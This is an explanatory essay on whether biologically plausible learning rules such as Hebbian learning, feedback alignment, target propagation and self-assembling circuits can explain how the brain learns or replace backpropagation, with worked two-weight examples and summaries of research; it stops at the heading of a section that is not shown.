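# Biologically Plausible Learning Rules: Explaining the Brain or Replacing Backpropagation

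## How deep networks learn, and why backpropagation is a poor literal model of the brain

A learning rule determines how each connection in a network changes with experience. It is biologically plausible if a real nervous system could carry it out. Researchers in both neuroscience and machine learning look for such rules, but they differ on which facts about brains a rule must respect, so a claim of plausibility is clear only when it states its constraints. Some may require only that a connection changes in response to signals present at that connection, while others may also require that neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses or that learning never pauses for a separate training phase.

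Researchers judge nearly every proposed rule against backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training artificial neural networks. In Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*, the psychologist James McClelland calls it the basis for all the deep learning systems that came after it. Backpropagation works extremely well on computers but has serious problems as a description of what happens in the brain, and a little arithmetic shows where most of them come from.

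### Neurons, weights and the loss

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. The weight stands for the strength of a synapse, the junction at which one biological neuron signals to another. Engineers arrange these neurons in layers, so that the activities of one layer become the inputs of the next. If h_(l-1) is the list of activities in one layer and W_l is the table of weights leading out of it, the next layer computes

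a_l = W_l h_(l-1) and h_l = f(a_l).

The first layer holds the input, such as the darkness of each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit. The last layer holds the output. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a single output y and a target t, a common choice is half the squared error, ½(y − t)². The gradient lists how fast the loss would change as each connection strength, or weight, increases. If every weight is changed by a small enough amount in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry, the loss falls.

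A chain of two connections is enough to show the difficulty. Let the input be 1, the first weight w1 = 0.5 and the second weight w2 = 2, and let f be the identity function, so the chain is linear. The hidden neuron then has activity 0.5 and the output is 1. If the target is 0, the loss is 0.5. Both weights contributed to this loss, and the problem is to work out how much each should change.

The credit assignment problem is working out how much each connection contributed to an error, so that the right ones change. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives the example of a child learning to name letters. When the child says the wrong name, the fault may lie in synapses in visual areas, speech areas, the association areas between them, or all of these. A parent's correction concerns only the spoken word, but the useful changes may be many synapses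 upstream.

### Hebbian learning and trial and error

In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger, and for decades this rule was neuroscientists' main explanation of how synapses change. In the rule's simplest mathematical form, the change in a connection's weight is a small constant times the activity of the sending neuron times the activity of the receiving neuron. Both activities are present at the synapse, so the rule requires no unusual biological mechanism.

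Hebb's rule can also pick up regularities in a network's input. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) lists networks with Hebbian learning that store and recall patterns, organise themselves into maps of their inputs, and, with one added term that keeps the weights bounded, extract the main directions of variation in a set of data. But the rule contains no term for the error, so it can move the output away from the target. In the two-weight chain, with a step size of 0.1, it adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the first weight and 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 to the second, and the output rises from 1 to about 1.13, away from the target. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*, Daniel Yamins, a computational neuroscientist at Stanford, calls the rule a "very narrow, particular and not very sensitive"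 way of using error information.

Trial and error does use the error. It changes a weight slightly, checks whether the loss rises or falls, and keeps the changes that lower it. Raising w1 by 0.01 raises the output to 1.02 and the loss by about 0.02, a rate of roughly 2. The same change to w2 raises the loss by about 0.005, a rate of roughly 0.5. These two rates are the gradient, and the method finds them without using information about the network's wiring.

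Testing one weight at a time takes too many trials. Geoffrey Hinton estimates in his 2014 lecture slides, *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, that the human brain has about 10^14 synapses and a human life lasts about 10^9 seconds. At one synapse per second, a lifetime of testing would cover one synapse in a hundred thousand. Nudging all the weights at once tests them in the same trial, but the loss is a single number that reflects every nudge together, so the effect of any one weight is hard to separate from the others. Averaging over many trials can recover it, but the number of trials needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

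Trial and error can still be useful. *Biased Random-Walk Learning* reviews work in which Bremermann and Anderson showed that a random walk through the space of possible weights, biased towards improvement, could train networks to perform the same complex, nonlinear mappings as backpropagation. But the method scales poorly, and Hinton doubts that natural selection could have failed to find something more efficient. That expectation is weak evidence on its own, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

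Many neuroscientists prefer a compromise between Hebbian learning and trial and error. A synapse records that its two neurons were recently active together, and a chemical such as dopamine, released widely when things go better than expected, then converts the record into a lasting change. The chemical acts as a scalar teaching signal, one number broadcast to all neurons. Izhikevich showed in 2007 that such a rule can handle a reward that arrives some time after the activity that earned it, and others have used similar rules to solve decision-making tasks. Even so, according to *Diffusing Blame* (2026), nobody had demonstrated these methods with deep networks on the standard tests of continuous control, in which a program moves a simulated body. Von Hünerbein and colleagues attribute the limit to the way these chemicals spread by diffusion, which makes them act slowly and on many neurons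 at once.

Faster chemistry would not solve the whole problem, because a broadcast number can signal that the output was too high but not which hidden neurons were pushing it up and which were pushing it down. Those two groups need opposite corrections. Backpropagation supplies the direction for each neuron, which depends on the connections between that neuron and the output.

### How backpropagation assigns credit

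Several people arrived at backpropagation separately, among them Paul Werbos in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a paper in *Nature* in 1986. The algorithm first runs the network forwards and stores every layer's activity. It then computes an error term for each neuron, starting at the output and working back. In the last layer L, with half the squared error as the loss, the error term is

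δ_L = (h_L − t) times f'(a_L),

where f' is the slope of the activation function and the multiplication is element by element. For each earlier layer it is

δ_l = (W_(l+1)^T δ_(l+1)) times f'(a_l).

The superscript T means that the algorithm uses the table of forward weights with its rows and columns exchanged, which amounts to running the same connections in reverse. A neuron's error term is thus the sum of the error terms it feeds into, each multiplied by the strength of the connection leading there. Once the error terms are in hand, the weights change by

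ΔW_l = −η δ_l h_(l-1)^T,

where η is the step size.

In the two-weight chain, every slope is 1. The output's error term is 1 − 0 = 1. The gradient for w2 is that error term times the hidden activity, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The hidden neuron's error term is w2 times the output's error term, 2 × 1 = 2, and the gradient for w1 is the hidden neuron's error term times the input, 2 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, w1 falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and w2 falls from 2 to 1.95. The new output is 0.3 × 1.95 = 0.585, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

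The backward pass produced the same two rates as the nudges, but computed both at once. In a network of any size, one forward and one backward pass give the whole gradient, using a small multiple of the computation needed for the forward pass alone. This efficiency explains much of backpropagation's dominance. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys the main families of neural network and finds that designs for the forward computation have multiplied, while the largest systems still learn by backpropagation or its close relatives.

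In the example, the correction to w1 was 0.2 because w2 was 2. If w2 had been 4, the same output error would have produced a correction twice as large, and if w2 had been negative, the correction would have been in the opposite direction. The right change at the first connection therefore depends on the strength of the second, which in a brain is a physical property of a different synapse on a different cell.

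### The objections from physiology

The standard objection is that brains need local learning rules, which use only information physically available at the connection being changed. In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) derive this requirement from hardware where storage and processing occupy the same place, so a weight can respond only to variables present there. They recommend specifying those variables before the formula that combines them. In backpropagation, the final weight change is the product of the sending neuron's activity and the receiving neuron's error term, which has nearly the same form as Hebb's rule. This update would be local if the error term were present in the receiving neuron, so the biological objections mostly concern how the error term could get there and what else it would do there.

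**Weight transport** is the oldest and most famous objection. Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, compared backpropagation with several other models, including his own adaptive resonance theory. As Kolen and Pollack (1994) summarise the criticism in *Backpropagation without weight transport*, using the same connections to compute activity and to carry errors back would require information to flow both ways through a synapse, which synapses do not allow. A second set of fibres running backwards could avoid this, but those fibres would need the same strengths as the forward ones. In the chain, a feedback connection from the output to the hidden neuron would need a strength of 2 at first and 1.95 after the first step. Whittington and Bogacz note that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always, and that even a complete set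 of return connections would still have to come to match the strengths of the forward ones.

This objection rules out a literal reading, in which the brain copies its forward weights into a feedback path, but it is much weaker against looser readings. Kolen and Pollack proved and then demonstrated that a network can do the equivalent of backpropagation without this copying. Each forward connection and its matching feedback connection receive the same change at every step, and both decay slightly, so any initial difference between them shrinks. If the forward weight starts at 2 and the feedback weight at 5, a decay of one per cent per step cuts the gap from 3 to about 1.1 after a hundred steps. Later work on feedback alignment showed that fixed random feedback can also train some networks. The objection therefore leaves open whether the cortex has some other way of reaching a similar result.

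**Signed errors.** An error term can be positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. A given neuron also generally either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a regularity known as Dale's law. Theorists have suggested ways round this, such as coding errors as departures from a baseline rate or using separate populations of neurons for positive and negative errors. It is unclear how well these would work in noisy tissue. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a detailed model of cortex with dedicated error neurons and then varied the properties of individual cells. Varying the neurons that represent the input barely hurt performance, but even small variation in the error neurons made training fail. They traced the failure to shifts in baseline that flipped the sign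 of the error, which matters more than its size. Their model allows error neurons to take negative values and ignores Dale's law, and they list both as problems still to solve. Representing signed errors looks difficult for any proposal, but not impossible.

**In backpropagation, error terms change the weights but not the neurons' activity.** The hidden neuron in the chain receives an error term of 2, yet its activity stays at 0.5 until the next input arrives. In the cortex, feedback also changes activity. In the late 1990s, Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues found that when monkeys attended to an object, the cortical neurons representing that object became more active, an effect Roelfsema attributes to feedback. Max and colleagues, who favour a backpropagation-like account of the cortex, accept that the signals that drive learning in living brains also strongly influence activity. *The neural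 coding framework for learning generative models* also criticises backpropagation because its error signals do not directly improve the network's current representation of the world.

This is probably the most damaging objection to the literal model, because cortical feedback has been observed to alter neurons' activity, which conflicts with how backpropagation works. The weight transport objection is that nobody has found the required mechanism, and a clever enough circuit might supply a substitute. Anyone who wants to keep backpropagation as a theory of the brain has to explain how feedback can alter a neuron's activity without spoiling the learning signal, or else make the altered activity carry that signal. Hinton's slides take the second approach, using the rate of change of a neuron's activity to represent its error.

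A related problem is timing. Activity must cross the whole network before an error can be computed and sent back, and by then, as von Hünerbein and colleagues point out, the neurons may already be responding to something else. A computer can store the old activities until the error arrives. The problem is worse for tasks that unfold over time, where the usual extension of the algorithm replays the network's history in reverse order. This too is a serious objection, since animals take in new input continuously and have no obvious place to keep an exact record of every neuron's past activity.

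Other objections carry less weight than their frequent repetition suggests. Biological neurons send spikes, whereas artificial ones exchange continuous numbers. Hinton lists this first among "three obvious reasons" why the brain cannot be doing backpropagation, then sets it aside because a spike train can represent an underlying rate and gradient learning tolerates noise well if the noise is unbiased. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired approaches to AI, lists first the objection that backpropagation needs exact gradients. This objection applies only to an exact implementation, which few people now defend. Max and colleagues say outright that the cortex does not run the algorithm as formulated in machine learning.

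Roelfsema objects that the brain has no teacher to tell each motor neuron whether it should be on or off. But backpropagation doesn't need a target for every neuron. It needs only a loss that depends on the output, and that loss can measure how well a network predicts its own next input. Any theory in which learning reduces an error must still explain where the brain gets its loss. Catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old knowledge during new learning, is also not limited to backpropagation. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, calls it a basic fault of backpropagation but acknowledges that it can affect any algorithm that updates shared weights using the gradient on current data alone. A local rule that computed the same gradient would have the same problem.

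### How the question faded and came back

Grossberg's criticism reached specialists, but two years later Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, took up the subject in *Nature*. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) granted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties and had seemed to promise a fresh approach to the brain. But he judged most of the networks unrealistic in important respects and wrote that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". Whittington and Bogacz describe the resulting view, that the algorithm is too complicated for the brain to implement, as a dogma that lasted about thirty years.

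Some researchers, including Kolen and Pollack, went on looking for a biological version of backpropagation, but from the mid-1990s the question attracted much less attention. Machine learning had moved towards other methods, and few people were drawn to a theory of the brain based on an algorithm that engineers were abandoning. One exception was an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, reported by Newswise in 1997, on a simple network of three neurons from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. When the researchers induced a lasting weakening at an output synapse, the weakening spread back to the input synapse. Mu-ming Poo, one of the team, said they had deliberately named the effect "back propagation" because it might supply part of the mechanism. The experiment showed that influence can travel backwards through a neuron, but a spreading weakening falls well short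 of an error term, which must have the right sign and size for each cell.

The revival followed the success of deep networks. In 2007 the organisers of a leading AI conference turned down a workshop on the subject, so its proponents held an unofficial one alongside, where Hinton spoke on how the brain might learn. Within a few years, faster computers and much larger datasets had made deep learning the dominant method in AI. Because backpropagation had solved hard problems of vision and language, it became a serious candidate for explaining how brains solve them, or at least a standard that other explanations had to meet. *Deep Learning*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, placed credit assignment at the centre of current thinking about how artificial and real brains are related.

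Some critics remained unconvinced. After Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Grossberg repeated the weight-transport objection in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*. In a 2017 interview that Grossberg quotes with approval, Hinton himself said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, doubted that the brain works that way, and proposed to "throw it all away and start over".

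That last remark could be a comment on neuroscience or a programme for engineering, and researchers have pursued both. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped organise the 2007 meeting, told Quanta Magazine that unlocking the brain's principles might help AI and also "has value in its own right". One aim is to explain the brain by finding the rule or rules that real nervous systems use to coordinate changes across many layers of neurons. The other is to replace backpropagation in machines with a rule that trains them better or at lower cost, whether or not any brain uses it.

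## The case for treating learning rules as explanations of the brain

Physiologists know a good deal about how a single synapse changes. Experiments since the 1990s have shown that a synapse usually strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and usually weakens if it fires just after. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity. But these measurements describe one pair of cells, and don't explain how millions of such changes, spread over many layers, produce a useful ability such as naming a letter correctly.

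For researchers who want to explain the brain, a learning rule is a hypothesis about how the brain coordinates changes across its synapses, whether or not engineers could use the same rule. The hypothesis specifies what information reaches each synapse and how the synapse changes in response, and it includes a reason to expect the combined changes to improve the whole network.

Some of these researchers also expect practical benefits. In *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, Michalowski (2026) reports that Qianli Liao, a neuroscientist at MIT, points to brain-computer interfaces that restore communication or let paralysed patients control artificial limbs. Liao argues that such devices depend on knowing the rules by which neurons affect one another, which is "not achievable by just designing a circuit that works very well". This overstates the case, since existing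 interfaces already let some paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm. But an accurate account of how the brain learns would plausibly help a device that has to work with a brain while it is learning.

### Three kinds of model

Bredenberg and Savin (2024), in *Desiderata for Normative Models of Synaptic Plasticity*, divide models of synaptic change into three overlapping kinds. A phenomenological model summarises experimental results. For spike-timing-dependent plasticity, it might be an exponential curve relating the interval between two spikes to the expected change in synaptic strength. The curve fits the data and predicts similar data, but does not describe the underlying chemistry.

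A mechanistic model explains the same data by physical causes, such as the flow of calcium into the cell, the behaviour of particular ion channels, and the shape of the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. It can predict the results of new experiments, such as blocking one of those channels. The two kinds of model overlap, because early mechanistic models often contain black boxes, steps that their builders assume without knowing how the cell carries them out.

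A normative model explains a learning process by the function it improves. A researcher starts with a task, works out how synapses should change to do it well, and then compares the result with biology. Even a complete mechanistic account of spike-timing-dependent plasticity could leave unclear what an animal gains from it, which is what a normative model is meant to explain. Most work on biological versions of backpropagation is normative.

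In a preprint of the same review, Bredenberg and Savin (2023) describe how a theorist can choose a function that is too simple or one that merely restates the data. A Hebbian rule that extracts the main directions of variation in its input has a clear function, but one too simple to account for sensory cortex, where neurons respond selectively to textures and kinds of object. A theorist could also declare that the goal of a circuit is to behave exactly as experimenters have observed it to behave, but this would fit all the data without explaining any of it.

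Data cannot fully settle the choice either. Bredenberg and Savin prove that if a rule always lowers some loss, it also lowers every smooth increasing function of that loss, such as its exponential. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because all these functions rank any two networks the same way. A more serious problem is that different goals can produce similar changes. For example, a neuron may keep its excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance because balance is useful in itself, or the balance may be a by-product of learning to predict its inputs.

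### What a good explanation would have to do

Bredenberg and Savin list seven requirements for a normative model, partly to guide theorists while direct experimental tests remain scarce. The first is that the learning rule must improve performance on a stated objective. Simulations can show this only for the networks and tasks simulated, and small changes in settings can alter the result. A mathematical argument is therefore preferable where one exists, although such arguments usually need restrictive assumptions.

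The second requirement is locality. Bredenberg and Savin call it "a slippery concept", because nobody has a complete list of the signals available at a synapse. In practice, theorists tend to call a rule local if it uses only reasonably simple functions of signals that a synapse might have. Locality conflicts with the first requirement because of the credit assignment problem, and Bredenberg and Savin regard this conflict as the main reason models struggle with the remaining requirements.

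The third requirement is a plausible architecture. A model should not depend on wiring that experiments have shown to be absent, and ideally it should work with spiking neurons, separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, and several layers. Without this requirement, a theorist could always satisfy the demand for locality by inventing a wire that delivers the signal each synapse needs.

The next two requirements concern time. A model of sequential tasks must link an outcome to activity that came well before it, for example through an eligibility trace, a temporary local record that a synapse was recently active. It must also learn during behaviour if the animal does. Many older algorithms need a separate phase in which neurons are active only for learning, which might describe sleep but not learning while an animal moves.

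Sixth, the rule must keep working as inputs and tasks become more complex. Bredenberg and Savin don't require it to match human performance or the best machine learning, which they think benefits in many ways from being biologically implausible. Finally, the model must make experimentally testable predictions about single neurons, circuits, feedback signals or behaviour.

They score several families of algorithms on the first six. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, relies on random fluctuations in neurons' activity. A broadcast reward signal strengthens the fluctuations that tend to precede reward, which makes REINFORCE one of the scalar methods described in the previous section. It meets every requirement except scalability, because adding neurons or delaying the reward makes its estimates noisier. Backpropagation scales well, but it is not local and has not been shown to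 work during behaviour.

Methods that approximate the gradient do best, passing all six requirements, although some of the evidence comes only from simulations. This result is less impressive than it looks because an algorithm family passes a requirement if a single study has shown that it can be met, and the passes for approximate-gradient methods come from several papers about different models. Each requirement is evidently achievable, but Bredenberg and Savin acknowledge that meeting all of them together has proved extremely difficult.

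### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment, one of those approximate-gradient methods, did much to revive interest in the subject. For decades, weight transport had seemed to rule out anything like backpropagation in the cortex. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) investigated how much symmetry between forward and feedback connections is necessary. Their feedback alignment algorithm leaves the forward calculation unchanged but sends errors back through fixed random weights.

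In the two-weight chain from the previous section, this means replacing w2 in the backward path with a fixed random number b. With an input of 1 and an error e = y − t, the weights change by

Δw1 = −η b e and Δw2 = −η e w1.

The change to w2 is the same as in backpropagation. The change to w1 no longer depends on w2, so information about one synapse's strength doesn't have to reach the other.

Let b = 0.3, with w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2, a target of 0 and a step size of 0.1 as before. The error is 1, so w1 falls by 0.03 to 0.47 and w2 falls by 0.05 to 1.95. The output drops from 1 to about 0.917, whereas backpropagation lowered it to 0.585. The change in w1 is small because b is much smaller than w2, but it is in the right direction. If b had been −0.3, w1 would have risen to 0.53 and the output to about 1.03.

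The method therefore seems to depend on b and w2 having the same sign, which nothing guarantees at the start. The surprising discovery was that learning itself tends to bring the forward weights into agreement with the feedback weights. In the chain, the reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Multiply the change in w2 by b, and multiply the change in w1 by w1. Both products equal −η b e w1, so

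b Δw2 = w1 Δw1.

For small steps, the right-hand side is the change in w1²/2, so b·w2 − w1²/2 stays constant throughout training. If w1 starts near zero and grows in either direction, w1²/2 rises, and b·w2 must rise by the same amount. w2 therefore moves in the positive direction if b is positive and in the negative direction if b is negative.

For example, suppose b is 0.3 and the target is 1, but w1 starts at 0 and w2 starts at −0.1, which is the wrong sign. The constant is then −0.03. At first the output moves slightly the wrong way, to about −0.01. Once w1 passes 0.245, w2 becomes positive and the changes to both weights raise the output. The chain reaches its target with w1 at about 0.87 and w2 at about 1.15, so the forward weight w2 has adapted to the fixed feedback weight b by taking on its sign.

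The argument depends on w1 growing. In the original chain, where the target is 0, w1 shrinks towards zero and w2 falls from 2 to about 1.58, so b·w2 falls a little but keeps its sign. In their experiments with linear networks, Lillicrap and colleagues started all the forward weights very close to zero, where weights normally grow during learning.

In a larger network, a table of random numbers B replaces b. Information about B first accumulates in the early weights, because B determines how they change. The early weights then shape the activity of the hidden neurons, which shapes the changes in the later weights. Lillicrap and colleagues showed this by training one layer at a time, first adjusting the early weights with the later ones frozen and then doing the reverse. After these two phases, errors sent through B could train the hidden layer effectively.

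They also compared feedback alignment with backpropagation on a standard set of handwritten digit images. Over 20 runs, the mean error on new images was 2.1 per cent for feedback alignment and 2.4 per cent for backpropagation. Randomly deleting half the forward and half the feedback connections raised feedback alignment's error to 2.4 per cent. In a more realistic network, neurons fired at random in discrete pulses, and the forward and feedback signals ran at the same time without pauses. Its error was 1.8 per cent. Lillicrap and colleagues chose the learning settings to suit backpropagation, which makes the comparison more convincing, although they searched by hand for a suitable scale for B.

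Feedback alignment showed that, at least for tasks like these, deep networks can get useful error signals without the precise symmetry that theorists had treated as necessary. This helps explain the brain even if no brain uses the algorithm, because it removes a reason for rejecting a class of theories.

Feedback alignment has obvious weaknesses as a literal account of the cortex. Its feedback weights are fixed, whereas feedback synapses in the cortex change. In the basic version, as in backpropagation, error signals alter the weights but not the neurons' activity. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in real circuits probably affects activity too, and leave for future work the question of how the same connections could support both perception and learning.

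### Errors as changes in activity

In 2020, Timothy Lillicrap returned to this problem with Adam Santoro, Luke Marris, Colin Akerman and Geoffrey Hinton in *Backpropagation and the brain*, a review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. They proposed the NGRAD hypothesis, short for "neural gradient representation by activity differences". According to the hypothesis, feedback moves neurons towards activities that would have produced a better output. Each neuron then learns from the difference between its activity with and without this feedback, or at an earlier and a later moment, which serves as its error term.

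Representing a neuron's error as the change in its activity when feedback arrives would solve several problems. The activity before and after feedback both occur in the receiving neuron, so a synapse there could change in proportion to their difference without information from elsewhere. The difference can also be negative, even though a firing rate cannot. If a neuron fires 20 times a second before the feedback arrives and 18 times a second afterwards, the drop of 2 indicates that its activity should have been lower. The theory also predicts that feedback alters activity, which it does not do in backpropagation.

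The hypothesis covers a family of algorithms, and difference target propagation, which Dong-Hyun Lee, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, shows clearly how one of them can work. Instead of sending an error backwards, the network sends back a target, a slightly better activity for each layer. The output layer's target is its actual output moved a little way towards the right answer. For each earlier layer, the target is

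ĥ_(l-1) = h_(l-1) + g_l(ĥ_l) − g_l(h_l),

where h is the actual activity, ĥ is the target, and g_l is a feedback function that the network has trained to undo the forward step, so that g_l(h_l) comes close to h_(l-1). Each layer then changes its incoming weights to bring its activity closer to its target.

In the two-weight chain, the forward step multiplies the hidden activity by 2, so a perfect feedback function multiplies by 0.5. The hidden activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. If the output's target is 0.9, the hidden neuron's target is 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.45. The hidden activity is 0.05 above its target, so w1 should fall, as it does under backpropagation.

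The last term in the formula corrects for imperfect feedback. Suppose g multiplies by 0.4 instead of 0.5. Simply sending the output's target through g would give the hidden neuron a target of 0.36. Even if the output were right, this method would give a target of 0.4 for an activity of 0.5, so the network would unlearn a correct answer. With the correction, the target is 0.5 + 0.36 − 0.4 = 0.46. When the output is on target, the corrected target equals the hidden neuron's actual activity.

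The feedback function learns to reconstruct one layer's activity from the next layer's, so target propagation needs no copy of the forward weights. Target propagation also doesn't compute the gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the output error by w2 to get the hidden neuron's error, whereas target propagation with a perfect feedback function divides by w2. For the same output error, doubling w2 to 4 would double the error term under backpropagation but halve the difference under target propagation, because a smaller change in the hidden neuron would be enough to correct the output. In a chain, the correction has the same sign under both methods, but in wide networks they can change the weights in different directions.

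The main difficulty for the NGRAD hypothesis is that activity changes for many reasons. Attention and new stimuli both raise it, for example. A cell that treated every change as an error would learn the wrong things, so it must be able to distinguish the learning signal, perhaps by its timing or by where on the neuron it arrives. Some models assign the signal to the apical dendrites, long branches that receive much of the feedback in the cortex and can operate partly independently of the cell body. Others rely on bursts of spikes. These are reasonable guesses, and experimenters have begun to look for such signals in animals. But the general hypothesis is compatible with so many versions that evidence against one of them does not refute it. Difference target propagation has a further problem, since Bredenberg and Savin found no demonstration that target propagation can learn during behaviour.

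### Circuits that assemble themselves

Feedback alignment and target propagation both assume a circuit that is already in place. In feedback alignment, for instance, every hidden neuron has its own error signal, and the wiring that matches signals to neurons is part of the design. In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (preprint 2024; *PNAS*, October 2026), Liao, Ziyin and colleagues ask how biology could have built such a circuit, and they propose self-organisation as the test of biological plausibility.

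On this account, plausibility is a matter of degree. A model may show only how the forward weights organise themselves and assume the circuit that adjusts them. A more complete model would also derive that circuit, and a still more complete one would derive the anatomy that contains it, or even the developmental programme that produces the anatomy. By this standard, backpropagation and feedback alignment both rank low, since they organise little except their weights.

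To show that a model can go further, Liao and colleagues built a circuit called the Self-Assembling Motif, or SAM. It has an ascending stream of neurons that processes the input and a descending stream that carries errors. Connections within each stream drive activity from layer to layer. Connections between the streams deliver teaching signals and do not affect firing. All four sets of connections, one within each stream and one in each direction between them, start random and change with experience. The streams need not have the same number of neurons, so no neuron has a designated partner.

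Every connection follows essentially the same rule. The connection's strength changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times a signal at the receiving neuron, and decays slightly at each step. For connections within a stream, that signal comes from the other stream.

Two kinds of order have to emerge for the circuit to learn well, the first in the connections between the streams. Let V be the table of weights from one ascending layer to its neighbouring descending layer, and U the table of weights in the other direction. Both change by the product of the same two sets of activities and decay at the same rate. If their learning rates also match, V and U^T converge by the mechanism Kolen and Pollack found in 1994. Liao and colleagues describe that algorithm as a special case of their own circuit.

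The second kind of order is a match between the whole feedback route and the forward route in reverse. If both matches were perfect, the forward weights would change by

ΔW = η H ΔW_gradient − γW,

where ΔW_gradient is the change that gradient descent would make, γ is the rate of decay, and H = UU^T, restricted to the neurons that are active, is a table that the circuit has learned. H can stretch or shrink the step in different directions but cannot make it oppose the gradient step. Liao and colleagues prove that the first match arises, but not the second. They observed that the mismatch between the routes usually shrank in successful runs, and leave open when and why it does.

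They tested the circuit on seven sets of small images and averaged five runs for each method. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten categories, SAM classified 51.9 per cent correctly, against 50.4 per cent for backpropagation and 47.9 per cent for feedback alignment. SAM scored slightly higher than backpropagation on six of the seven sets and 0.05 percentage points lower on the other. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, they let only the forward weights learn and kept all the other connections at their random starting values. The network then classified about 40 per cent correctly, no better than a linear model. Letting U learn as well raised the figure to about 46 per cent, and the full result required all four sets of connections to learn.

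The circuit starts with very little order, yet it learns about as well as backpropagation in the same small setting. This matters more than its small advantage over backpropagation, which is not very informative. The circuit has four learning rates to adjust, Liao and colleagues chose the best of 64 combinations, and all the methods they compared remained far below what larger networks of a different design achieve on CIFAR-10. Accuracy peaked when the descending stream had roughly five to eight times as many connections as the ascending one. This is suggestive because feedback connections also greatly outnumber forward ones in parts of the visual system, although a match this loose could have many causes.

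The proof also assumes that V and U learn at the same rate, but Liao and colleagues report that the circuit worked best when V had the lowest of the four learning rates and U the highest. This is probably not a serious problem, because with unequal rates V and U^T become proportional instead of equal.

Other limits matter more for a theory of the brain. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a *PNAS* commentary, Huh (2026) points out that small mismatches between the forward and feedback routes compound from layer to layer, so early layers in a deep network receive the least reliable signals. Liao and colleagues present one run with four hidden layers in which training broke down, although they chose it as an illustration and say that adjusting the learning rates can often prevent this. Huh also notes that the descending stream has no record of which ascending neurons were silent for a given input,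 so it sends errors through them as if they had been active. This might do more harm on harder tasks than it does on these images.

The circuit also processes a still image completely before any error travels back, so it shares backpropagation's timing problem. And it requires connections that carry teaching signals without contributing to ordinary firing. Experiments have found teaching signals in separate compartments of cortical neurons, but according to Huh, nobody has yet directly demonstrated such connections in the cortex.

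It is harder to say whether self-organisation is the right test. One could reply to Liao and colleagues that evolution could have produced whatever circuit a theory needs. They answer that this would explain any circuit equally well, including ones that don't exist, and so cannot account for a particular one. That is a fair answer to a lazy appeal to evolution, but development can specify more than a circuit's rough layout. In the adult cerebellum, each Purkinje cell normally receives a single climbing fibre, which carries error signals, and Liao and colleagues themselves suggest that feedback alignment may suit these cells for that reason. Biology can evidently build one-to-one feedback in at least one place. Self-organisation is therefore useful for comparing how much different theories leave unexplained, but a low score is weak grounds for rejecting a theory.

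### The dispute over "biologically plausible"

The proposal also adds another definition of plausibility to the many that already exist. A year before the *PNAS* paper appeared, two of its authors had used a different one. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio, 2025) requires a plausible rule to be local, to work with many patterns of wiring, and to tolerate damage and imprecise neurons. The *PNAS* paper explicitly rejects the idea that plausibility is a checklist. Bredenberg and Savin judge that the family of methods that includes feedback alignment meets their criterion for architecture, while Liao and colleagues place feedback alignment close to backpropagation because its circuit is fixed in advance.

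In *Levels of biological plausibility* (2021), the cognitive scientist Bradley Love argues that claims of biological plausibility are empty because there is no level of detail at which a model becomes properly biological. The components of any mechanism can be broken down into smaller mechanisms. A model of neurons leaves out ion channels, and a model of ion channels leaves out their atoms. Love argues that researchers should instead name the findings a model ought to account for, and then compare how well rival models do so.

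Love is right that the label "biologically plausible" conveys almost nothing by itself. Two groups can both call their rules plausible after satisfying quite different constraints, and a reader who doesn't know which ones cannot compare the rules. But this criticism does little to weaken the case for using learning rules to explain the brain, because the better work already follows most of Love's recommendations. Bredenberg and Savin treat locality as a temporary substitute for experimental evidence. They allow theorists to propose mechanisms that nobody has observed, provided that the theorists state where the theory departs from current knowledge and how an experimenter could test it.

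Liao and colleagues use a more abstract criterion, but they also make predictions of this kind. They classify rules by which of the four types of connection exist between and within the two streams, and by which of those connections change with learning. In their scheme, feedback alignment requires the forward connections to change while the feedback connections stay fixed, whereas SAM requires all four types to change. They cite extensive evidence that, in the layer of mouse cortex where many feedback fibres end, synapses change in adulthood and change more during learning. This counts against fixed feedback as a description of that part of the brain, whichever definition of plausibility one uses.

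## The case for treating learning rules as replacements for backpropagation

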